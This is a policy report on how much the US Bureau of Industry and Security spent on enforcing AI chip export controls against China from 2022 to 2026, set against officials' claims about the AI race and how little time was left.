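# US spending on enforcement against AI chip smuggling, 2022–2025, as a test of resolve

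## What did the United States restrict, and who enforces the restriction?

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. For decades, American controls mostly covered weapons and civilian goods that could go into weapons. Since October 2022 they have also covered the processors companies use to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Restricted chips kept reaching Chinese buyers through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and critics asked whether an agency with a budget of about $191 million a year could enforce a ban that officials called vital to national security.

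### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large tables of numbers quickly. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through it, measures the error in each output, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next output slightly less wrong. Almost all of this work is multiplication. Because the multiplications hardly depend on one another, an AI chip can do many thousands at once, which makes it far faster than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia.

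The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that training a leading AI model takes thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. The chips all work on the same model and must constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. Developers can use fewer or older chips, but training then takes longer and costs more.

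The harm from a leak therefore depends on how many chips get through. CNAS judged that holding the flow to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder China's AI developers, so enforcement can succeed without stopping every chip. But chips are hard to police. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, points out in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that chips are made by the million and are easy to hide, whereas the machines that make them are heavy and sold in small numbers.

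### From the A100 to the H20

In August 2022, before BIS had published a general rule, the government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that this put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk. BIS issued the general rule on October 7. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it gave mainly military reasons, saying that China used such chips to produce advanced weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to commit human rights abuses. The rule also restricted sales of machinery for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence.

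Under the 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing-power score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second was a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second between the chip and its neighbours.

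For the Chinese market, Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 chips, called the A800 and H800, that kept the processing power but had slower links between chips. The links transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, slow enough for Nvidia to export the chips to China without a licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

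BIS closed this gap a year later with a package of rules, summarised in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It stopped using link speed as a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if its processing score was too high, or if it had too much processing power per square millimetre of silicon, which BIS called performance density. Without the density test, a company could have sold several small chips in place of one big one, each under the limit. Under the new rules, both the A800 and the H800 needed a licence.

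The 2023 package also dealt with middlemen. Exporters now needed a licence to send the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery. They also needed one to send the chips to a further group of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because of reports that buyers were using third countries to get around the controls. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in those countries, since it mainly wanted to see where the chips went. Singapore and Malaysia were outside the group, so a chip could still go to a buyer there without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know of an onward sale to China.

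BIS acted quickly in both 2022 and 2023. When companies complained about short notice, it replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts and acquire key chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 it gave industry generally 30 days, but then told Nvidia that the limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

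Nvidia reversed its A800 approach for its next Chinese model, the H20, cutting the processing score to just under 2,400, half the threshold, while keeping the memory and links fast. According to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters), the H20 was slower at training than Nvidia's other chips but competitive with some of them at inference, the step at which a finished model answers its users. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter before the order arrived. About four months after the order, the government began to license some H20 sales.

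BIS made two other changes that bear on smuggling. In December 2024 it imposed country-wide controls on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, including Singapore and Malaysia. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, so the licensing gap in Southeast Asia remained.

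### Chips from foreign factories

Nvidia designs its chips but contracts out their manufacture, chiefly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A chip can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler and on to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. American law still covers it, because US export regulations can apply to items made overseas with American components or technology, as BIS explains in *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. The foreign direct product rule is the part of those regulations that deals with American technology.

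The rule dates from 1959, and whether it applies depends on what the product is, how it was made, and where it is going. A product meets the manufacturing test if it was made directly from controlled US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was, even if it contains no American parts. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American machines and design software, so the test covers practically every advanced chip on the market.

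Until 2020 the rule applied mainly to military and other sensitive goods. That year BIS widened it to require a licence from any firm, in any country, that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI processors. In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to advanced computing chips bound for China and to a broader range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already under restriction. In 2023 it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million under the rule for selling Huawei hard drives made abroad on equipment derived from controlled American technology. The rule gives Washington a legal claim on a chip in Taipei or Kuala Lumpur, but someone still has to find out where the chip went.

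### Who does the enforcing

BIS does most of that work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the bureau's structure in *Export Controls* (2025). The bureau's Export Administration arm writes the regulations and handles licence applications. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make their own recommendation on an application, and disagreements go up through a formal dispute process. The Export Enforcement arm employs special agents with law-enforcement powers and analysts who look for suspicious buyers and shipments.

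Since fiscal year 2022, BIS has also housed an office for the information and communications supply chain, which deals with foreign technology entering the United States, such as Chinese or Russian components in internet-connected cars. The office does not police chip exports, but it shares BIS's appropriation, so an increase in the bureau's total budget does not necessarily mean it is spending more on export enforcement.

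CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* distinguishes licensing, which determines which sales are legal, from enforcement, which determines whether illegal sales go through anyway. The distinction matters because a government can tighten the rules at almost no cost to itself, but it needs staff to catch people who break them.

One of the cheaper tools is the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approves each addition. The list's weakness is that it names specific parties, so companies can restructure around it, as Huawei did when it sold its Honor phone business in 2020. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology.

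End-use checks are slower and more expensive. Before BIS grants a licence, an official may visit the buyer to confirm that it exists and that its stated purpose is plausible. After shipment, an official may visit again to see whether the goods are where they should be. According to CNAS, BIS carried out about 1,000 checks in 2021 across everything it controls, nine-tenths of them after shipment. Export control officers, BIS officials posted abroad to check buyers and deal with local authorities, do some of this work.

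All such visits depend on the host government, which can fail to schedule them. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government has not allowed a check within 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, a register of firms whose good faith it cannot confirm. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The threat has some force against a company that wants to keep buying American goods, but little against a shell company that exists to make one purchase.

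BIS agents investigate but cannot prosecute, so the Justice Department's National Security Division and local US attorneys bring criminal charges. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) works on export cases that touch on espionage or foreign governments. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, has its own agents for smuggling, and Customs and Border Protection can inspect and hold cargo leaving the country. Since February 2023, Justice and Commerce have run a joint Disruptive Technology Strike Force to coordinate these agencies' work on sensitive technology. BIS's budget is therefore only part of what the government spends on export enforcement, although none of the other agencies has export controls as its main business.

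Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties itself, without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The statute set the fixed amount at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $374,000 by 2025. For a $10 million shipment of servers, the maximum is $20 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

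A firm can face both criminal and civil penalties. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, and the Congressional Research Service puts its combined criminal and civil penalties at about $213 million. But many of an exporter's duties depend on what it knew about the end use of its goods, so a seller who asked few questions may be hard to punish.

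### How the agency gets its money

BIS can rewrite its own regulations but needs Congress to increase its funding. Early each year, the President sends Congress a budget request for every agency, covering the fiscal year that starts on October 1. House and Senate committees turn the requests into bills, and the amount that both chambers pass and the President signs is the enacted level, which may be higher or lower than the request. If no bill is ready by October 1, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly holds agencies at the previous year's funding and makes it hard for them to start anything new. Congress can also add money outside the annual cycle through a supplemental appropriation, typically for a war or a disaster. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Congress gave BIS a supplemental appropriation of $22.1 million in fiscal year 2022, to spend by September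 2024, on top of $141 million in regular funding, according to GAO. An agency may therefore be short of money because the President requested too little, Congress refused the request, or the budget came late.

In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the United States aimed to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. BIS tied its new controls to that aim at a public briefing six days after the October 2022 rule, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). BIS then had a budget of roughly $191 million a year, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. This report examines whether that funding matched the importance the government claimed for the controls.

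## What did officials say about how little time was left?

An official could support the chip ban without expecting AI to be decisive soon. Some officials wanted to keep the best processors out of Chinese weapons laboratories, and would have wanted that even if AI had stopped improving in 2022. Others thought that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work, and that the first country to reach that point would gain a large advantage. These beliefs call for different amounts of enforcement, so it matters which officials held each one, and when.

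Officials publicly made three claims, each stronger than the last. The denial claim is that China must not get the best chips, because it would use them for weapons and surveillance. The large-lead claim is that the United States must stay as far ahead of China as it can. The closing-window claim is that this lead is temporary and that the next few years will decide the outcome, usually because decisively powerful AI is only a few years away. The first two claims date from 2022. The third became common only in late 2024 and 2025, and was often made by people outside government.

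### 2022: weapons and a "decisive decade"

Sullivan said the United States needed as large a lead as possible on September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected that policy for "foundational" technologies, such as advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips. His well-known phrase therefore referred to chips. He mentioned AI as one part of computing, which he expected to matter most "over the coming decade" along with biotechnology and clean energy.

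In the same speech, Sullivan said that export controls could wear down an adversary, as he thought the controls on Russia were doing, if governments made them "robust, durable, and comprehensive". He cited the CHIPS Act's $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, the domestic half of the strategy, but gave no figure for enforcing the controls. Responsible Statecraft's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2022) reports that on October 12, five days after the rule, he spoke of a "decisive decade" for competition with China. A decade is a short time in foreign policy, but much longer than the two or three years that people in AI were talking about by 2025.

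The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the rule, so the rule itself rested on the denial claim. Of the 28 Chinese organisations under the tightened restrictions, the bureau linked four to supercomputers that officials believed had a role in nuclear explosives work. It mentioned long time spans, saying that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that American intelligence agencies expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

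BIS cited urgency as its reason for skipping advance public comment on its controls on chipmaking equipment. The urgency came from what China was already doing with the technology. BIS did not predict that AI was about to become far more powerful.

Some of the people behind the rule expected more from AI than BIS wrote into the rule. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, described their thinking in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview recorded in late 2025. He and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would drive progress in AI. Their main evidence was the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when trained with more computing power and data. They could not prove to sceptics that the trend would continue. Buchanan said that when they made the case for controls, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking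 instead, and that the controls made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

Buchanan was speaking with three years of hindsight, but he had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. That article supports his account of what he believed about chips, though it doesn't show that anyone in the White House in 2022 expected AGI by a particular date.

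### Late 2024 and early 2025: talk of speed

Two years later, officials were talking about a lead in AI itself. On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told agencies how to use, promote and protect American AI. He wrote that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating" and that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved slowly. He added that American developers might soon be unable to match those competitors' research spending without government support.

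Biden applied the large-lead claim to AI, and his description of the American advantage as a "head start" suggested that it might not last. But he gave no date by which AI might become decisively powerful. He wrote that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, and that AI "may" continue to become more powerful. His staff were just as vague about timing. In her *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), Brainard called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security "in coming years". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) said the effects on national security would come "in the near future".

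Sullivan sounded more alarmed, warning that day that the country might squander its "hard-earned lead", FedScoop reported. His remedy was for the government to adopt AI for national security more quickly. Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, made a similar point from outside government in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024). He wrote that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the lead would matter little. Catching smugglers could help protect the laboratories' lead but would not speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. An official could therefore believe that the lead was fragile and still not put chip enforcement first.

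The most urgent official statements came in the Biden administration's last days. At a White House briefing in January 2025, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He named the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. Shortly before he left office, he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He was still national security advisor, so this was an official claim that time was short, but he no longer had any say over a budget.

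In the same month, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its attempt to license chip exports to most of the world. BIS still justified its controls mostly with the denial claim, now extended from chips to finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited intelligence findings that advanced AI could support military operations and cyberattacks, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who had publicly asked for more money for BIS in December 2023, made both of the older claims to reporters. She said that the United States led the world in AI and that it was "critical that we keep it that way", and that adversaries could use AI to simulate nuclear weapons and develop biological ones (Defense One, 2025).

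BIS moved more slowly on this rule than it had in 2022. Sullivan said agencies had met over eight months to write it, Export Compliance Daily reported. Companies then had 120 days before most of the requirements applied. BIS could argue for the delay because the rule put new requirements on a fast-moving industry worldwide. But the delay also left the rule to a new administration, which rescinded it before companies had to comply.

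### Who said that AGI was close?

Soon after leaving government, Buchanan said he expected extraordinarily capable AI in "the next couple of years", quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He was speaking on March 4, 2025, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. He doubted that AI would fully meet the definition of AGI within about four years, but he expected something like it, including systems that could take over key parts of demanding jobs.

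He was a private citizen by then, so this wasn't an official forecast, but he said he had seen the trends while in the White House. Elsewhere in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office. This is good evidence that at least one senior adviser believed in a short timeline while still in government. It also suggests one reason such a belief might have had little effect on spending, since by his account the decisive years would come under the next administration.

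Buchanan's main examples of why it mattered who got there first were hacking and intelligence. An AI system that finds software flaws quickly helps a country both to break into other people's networks and to repair its own. AI could also search satellite images, since the United States collects more of them than its analysts can examine. He didn't want China to have these abilities while the United States lacked them.

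On this view, chip controls slow China down where it depends on foreign suppliers. Buchanan hoped the United States would use the time gained for safety work and coordination, possibly with China. He took DeepSeek as a sign that the controls were working, because its chief executive had named advanced chips, rather than money or talent, as the company's biggest obstacle. He also said DeepSeek had bought some of its chips legally and apparently smuggled others, and he wanted the government to "tighten the screws".

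People outside government were blunter. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term. In a passage that Gregory Allen read out on the CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework*, they argued that the first nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage over its development. They expected that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027.

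Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls with Buchanan and later joined Anthropic, gave a second reason to think that time was short. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that the American advantage in chipmaking depended on controlling the technology while China could not yet make it at home. Time could therefore run out either because someone builds decisive AI or because China no longer needs foreign chips.

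Anthropic had a commercial interest in the question. As Klein pointed out to Buchanan, AI developers generally wanted the controls and chip companies did not. Still, officials listened to the developers. Buchanan recalled that they mainly told the White House that powerful AI was coming much sooner than it thought. He also said his confidence in computing power came partly from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and colleagues.

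### Officials who wanted to sell more chips

Trump's officials also talked about a race, but many of them drew a different conclusion about exports. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. It makes a version of the large-lead claim, arguing that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

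That reasoning can favour exports, because a foreign data centre full of Nvidia chips enlarges the American ecosystem. Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI technology on the day the plan came out, and the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page lists the order alongside the plan. The plan also called for stronger enforcement of the chip controls, so the administration was proposing to sell more chips to friendly countries while monitoring more closely where they went.

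David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind American ones, a much shorter gap than Scharre's figure from the year before. He was still the most forceful advocate of fewer restrictions on sales abroad, because he feared that other countries would otherwise build on Chinese technology. He also doubted that smuggling happened on a large scale. He said the chips travel in two-ton server racks eight feet tall, so an inspector could easily check that they were where they should be.

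Sacks's argument depends heavily on being right about smuggling. Exports to Malaysia or the Gulf win customers with little harm to security if the chips stay there, but they help supply China if many of the chips move on. Even his position assumes that BIS has people to carry out the inspection he described. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, offered a different view from within the administration that same month. He told a House subcommittee that China was catching up quickly in AI chips and warned against a false sense of security.

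In December 2025 Trump went further than Sacks's argument about other countries and said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* noted that earlier that day, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced a $160 million smuggling case involving H100s and H200s. The H200 is considerably more powerful than the A100, which the government had barred in 2022. The decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that China must not get the best chips, unless one argues that Nvidia's newer chips were now the ones that mattered.

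### What each claim implies for enforcement spending

Biden sent his last full budget request to Congress in early 2024, months before the memorandum and about a year before Sullivan's interview with Axios. On the public record, then, it is fair to judge his requests by the denial and large-lead claims. The closing-window claim applies mainly to 2025, unless private beliefs like Buchanan's count as the government's own.

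Someone who believed only the denial claim would expect BIS to grow in line with its new work. The 2022 rule gave it a large new class of goods to police, so it would need more agents, analysts and officials abroad to visit buyers. Much of their work would focus on known military and supercomputing customers and the firms that buy for them. A weapons laboratory may need far fewer chips than a company training a leading model, so even a modest leak to the wrong buyer would matter. But the harm would build up over years of military modernisation, so steady increases through the ordinary yearly budget would be fast enough.

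Under the large-lead claim, the total number of smuggled chips matters, whoever buys them, because a commercial data centre in China narrows the lead just as a military one does. Enforcement would then have to grow with the worldwide trade in AI chips for as long as the competition lasted, especially in places such as Malaysia, where a buyer needed no licence. Sullivan's condition that controls be "robust, durable, and comprehensive" also supports this, since a control that smugglers can easily get around has none of those qualities.

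If little time is left, how soon funding arrives matters at least as much as how large it is, and the ordinary budget process is too slow. Suppose an official becomes convinced in March that AGI is two to three years away, just after the President's budget request has gone to Congress. The next request goes out early the following year, and the money arrives that October at the earliest. That 19-month wait takes up more than half of the remaining time if AGI is three years away and about four-fifths if it is two, and BIS still has to recruit and train people.

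Someone who believed little time was left would therefore look for faster methods. The President could ask for a supplemental appropriation, as happened for BIS after Russia invaded Ukraine, or reassign agents from the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. BIS could require licences for chip sales to Singapore and Malaysia. It could announce that requirement without new money, but it would need staff to process and check the licences.

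The White House could act quickly when it wanted to. In the October 2024 memorandum, Biden gave agencies 90 days to look for ways to speed up visas for people working on sensitive technologies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration had hired probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build the government's capacity to deal with AI. In the same interview, he said the best argument against the chip controls was that the government couldn't enforce them, and he described BIS as "chronically underfunded" in making that case. He rejected the argument because he thought the government could build the capacity. He said he would have strengthened enforcement if given another chance.

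## How much money and staff did the agency get, and who decided?

Buchanan called BIS "chronically underfunded". Congress refused all the extra money that the White House requested for 2024 and 2025. But the bureau's budget documents, which give the number of posts each request would fund and the purpose of every increase, show that the White House requested few extra enforcement staff. BIS would have had almost the same number of enforcement staff even if Congress had approved everything.

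The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted | Export Enforcement's part | New enforcement posts requested | Who held enforcement down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | 141.0, plus 22.1 for Ukraine | 72.3 | – | Budget passed seven months before the chip rule |
| 2023 | 199.5 | – | – | 191.0 | 85.8 | 24 | White House |
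| 2024 | 222.4 | – | – | 191.0 | 86.0 | 2 | White House on staff, Congress on money |
| 2025 | 223.4 | – | – | 191.0 | about 86 | 7 | White House on staff, Congress on money |
| 2026 | 303.0 | 303.0 | 211.0 | 235.0 | 122 | 226 | Congress, mainly the Senate |
| 2027 | 450.0 | – | – | – | 301 (requested) | 370 | – |

Export Enforcement, a branch of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had $86.0 million in 2024, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, which classes $54.7 million of that as defence-related and the rest as advancing commerce. The often-quoted figure of about $55 million for enforcement counts only the defence-related part. The full $86.0 million had to cover every controlled product, from firearms to aircraft parts, as well as a small office that stops American companies from joining foreign boycotts of Israel.

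### Small requests, then a freeze

In spring 2022, about six months before the chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress in its *Fiscal Year 2023 President's Budget Request* that its enforcement branch was "undersized by an order of magnitude". New enforcement cases involving China had risen 79% since 2019. Firearms investigations had risen 240% since 2020, when BIS took over controls on some guns from the State Department.

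Taken literally, "an order of magnitude" means the branch should have been ten times as large. The White House requested 24 more enforcement posts, an increase of 11%, and, in the same document, 114 posts for the new supply-chain office. It also took $841,000 from the export control officer programme, to match the programme's budget to its spending over the previous five years.

Congress gave the bureau $8.5 million less than the President requested for 2023, but the enforcement branch got all 247 posts in the request and slightly more money than planned. The cut fell on the supply-chain office and the bureau's management, which together got $30.9 million instead of $40.9 million. The size of the request therefore limited enforcement that year.

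But BIS could not fill the new posts at once. Over fiscal year 2023, Export Enforcement had the equivalent of 203 full-time staff for its 247 posts. The bureau as a whole ended the year with $10.3 million uncommitted, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request*. Even with a much larger budget in 2023, BIS would have needed a year or more to put the additional agents to work.

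The next budget request came out in March 2023, five months after the chip rule, and was the first chance to fund the rule's enforcement. The White House sought $222.4 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, 16% more than it had, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2024 President's Budget Request*. Just over half of the increase would have covered higher pay, rent and other running costs. The rest was for the supply-chain office and better data systems. The whole bureau would have gained four posts, including two in enforcement, both for a data-management project.

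Agencies start preparing budget requests many months before they appear, so the chip rule may have come too late to change this one. Timing can't explain the request a year later, which followed a public plea from Commerce Secretary Raimondo. In December 2023, she told a defence forum in California that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier. She compared its roughly $200 million to the cost of a few fighter jets and said the country should fund the bureau properly if it was serious.

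Three months after her speech, the White House requested $223.4 million for BIS for 2025, 17% more than the agency had. This included $32.4 million for new activities. The White House also expected existing activities to cost $18.2 million more, half of that because the Commerce Department would charge more for shared services, and proposed equal cuts to offset this. The request included seven more enforcement posts and ten posts to carry out Biden's executive order on AI safety.

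Timing explains part of the mismatch between the speech and the request. When Raimondo spoke, Congress had not yet passed a 2024 budget, so the $222.4 million request was still pending. She may have been urging Congress to approve that sum, which was almost the same as the White House's request in March. But if so, she was asking for a budget that would have added two people to enforcement.

BIS officials gave GAO another explanation. They said legal spending limits, such as those in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, constrained their staffing requests, and that they often cut the requests substantially before submitting them. That law dates from June 2023, so it may have affected the request for seven posts but cannot explain the earlier request for two. BIS's $191 million was also a very small part of an $82.5 billion bill that funds the Justice Department, NASA and others, so a White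 House that wanted another hundred agents could have paid for them by trimming something else.

In March 2024, the month of the 2025 request, Commerce's policy office described the bureau's growing workload in a document that identified a need for more enforcement and technical experts. The bureau's finance office, not the policy office, prepares the budget request. The document included staffing numbers, but GAO left them out of its audit because BIS called them highly preliminary, so it is impossible to say how far the President's request fell short of what Commerce's planners wanted.

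Congress gave BIS $191 million again for 2024. For 2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of an ordinary budget, and Trump signed it on March 15, 2025. The resolution generally froze funding at 2024 levels, but Congress could make exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) lists increases for two accounts in the same part of the budget, one for holding federal prisoners and one for the Justice Department's information systems, but none for BIS.

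BIS may have had less than $191 million to spend in 2025. Congress had labelled $20 million of the bureau's budget as emergency money, which it could spend only if the President agreed to the label. In March 2025, the White House accepted the label for only $1.44 billion of the $2 billion in emergency money across Commerce, Justice and the science agencies. The Congressional Research Service does not list which bureaus lost money. But Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) gives the House's proposed increase for 2026 as both $112 million and $132 million. The difference of exactly $20 million suggests, but doesn't prove, that BIS lost its emergency money.

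If Congress had provided everything Biden requested for 2025, Export Enforcement would have had $100.6 million, about $15 million more than it got. Half of the difference would have covered the rising cost of existing work, and the branch would have had 254 posts rather than 247. Congress froze the branch's funding, but Biden's requests would still have added few enforcement staff.

### The requests for 2026 and 2027

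The first request that would have changed the size of the branch came from the Trump administration in May 2025. It sought $303 million for BIS, including $106 million and 226 posts for enforcement. Of those posts, 193 were for special agents, when BIS had only about 150 criminal investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the increase by comparing caseloads. Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled 6 to 10. (Another passage in the same document puts the BIS average at 26 cases, plus 19 leads that had not yet become cases.)

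Kessler defended the request before a House subcommittee that June and called it a matter of national security in the AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The administration was trying to cut most other civilian spending. It proposed cutting the Commerce Department's overall budget by 13% while raising BIS's by 59%. That makes the request better evidence of priority than a similar increase in a year when every agency's budget was growing.

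In the House, an appropriations subcommittee backed the full $303 million for BIS even though its bill cut the Commerce Department by $264 million, according to Axios' *House approps panel approves Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025). The Senate committee voted 19–10 for only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Yet the Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 4.7% more than in 2025. Senators put most of the increase into programmes other than BIS, including some that Trump wanted to shrink or close.

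Congress settled on $235 million for 2026 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The Department of Commerce (2026) implied the same amount when it described its 2027 request as $215 million above the 2026 level. BIS received about 40% of the increase it requested. Export Enforcement got most of that money, but gained only 52 of the 226 posts.

By July 2026, Kessler was describing the branch in much the same terms as his predecessors had four years earlier. In his prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he said it should be "orders of magnitude larger" and that its resources were "spread too thin". The branch then had $122 million and 299 posts, and he asked for $301 million and 669 posts for 2027.

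The administration requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for the whole bureau in 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The $450 million is well over twice BIS's 2025 budget. The request had to compete for money in a tight bill, since the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut total spending in that part of the budget by $670 million. The administration wanted $20 million of the increase for investigations that support tariffs on imports such as steel and medicines, rather than for catching smugglers.

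Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The request included 290 agents and 23 support staff at a cost of nearly $152 million. By BIS's figures, its agents had brought in an average of more than $3.3 million each per year since 2012, which seemed to support his claim.

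But a few very large cases push up that average, such as the $1.19 billion in penalties against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In fiscal year 2024, BIS imposed about $6.5 million in civil penalties and obtained nearly $5 million in criminal fines, together less than $80,000 per investigator. Kessler reported $324 million in penalties for 2025. Fines may well cover the cost of agents over a decade, but they would be an unreliable guide to how many agents BIS needs in any one year, and a shell company that moves one shipment of chips and disappears pays no fine.

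### What the auditors found

GAO's audit, published in June 2025, covers 2013 to 2024. Over that time, the bureau's annual funding rose by $97 million, to $191 million, and its posts rose from 403 to 585. Of the 182 new posts, 104 were for the supply-chain office and 76 were for Export Enforcement, which grew from 171 posts to 247. Export Administration, the arm that handles licences, gained one post, for a total of 218.

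The audit shows that BIS's budget had doubled in cash terms over ten years and grown by 52% after inflation, which contradicts Raimondo's statement that it was the same as a decade before. Without the roughly $26 million that went to the supply-chain office, the rise was still about a third after inflation. Starting from 2013 slightly exaggerates the growth, because Congress cancelled $8.2 million of the bureau's money that year. Adjusting for both leaves a rise of about a fifth after inflation.

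Her complaint does fit the licensing staff, who handled 37,943 applications in 2023, up from 24,782 in 2013, with almost the same number of posts. Across the bureau as a whole, the workload had grown faster than the staff, but the budget had grown too.

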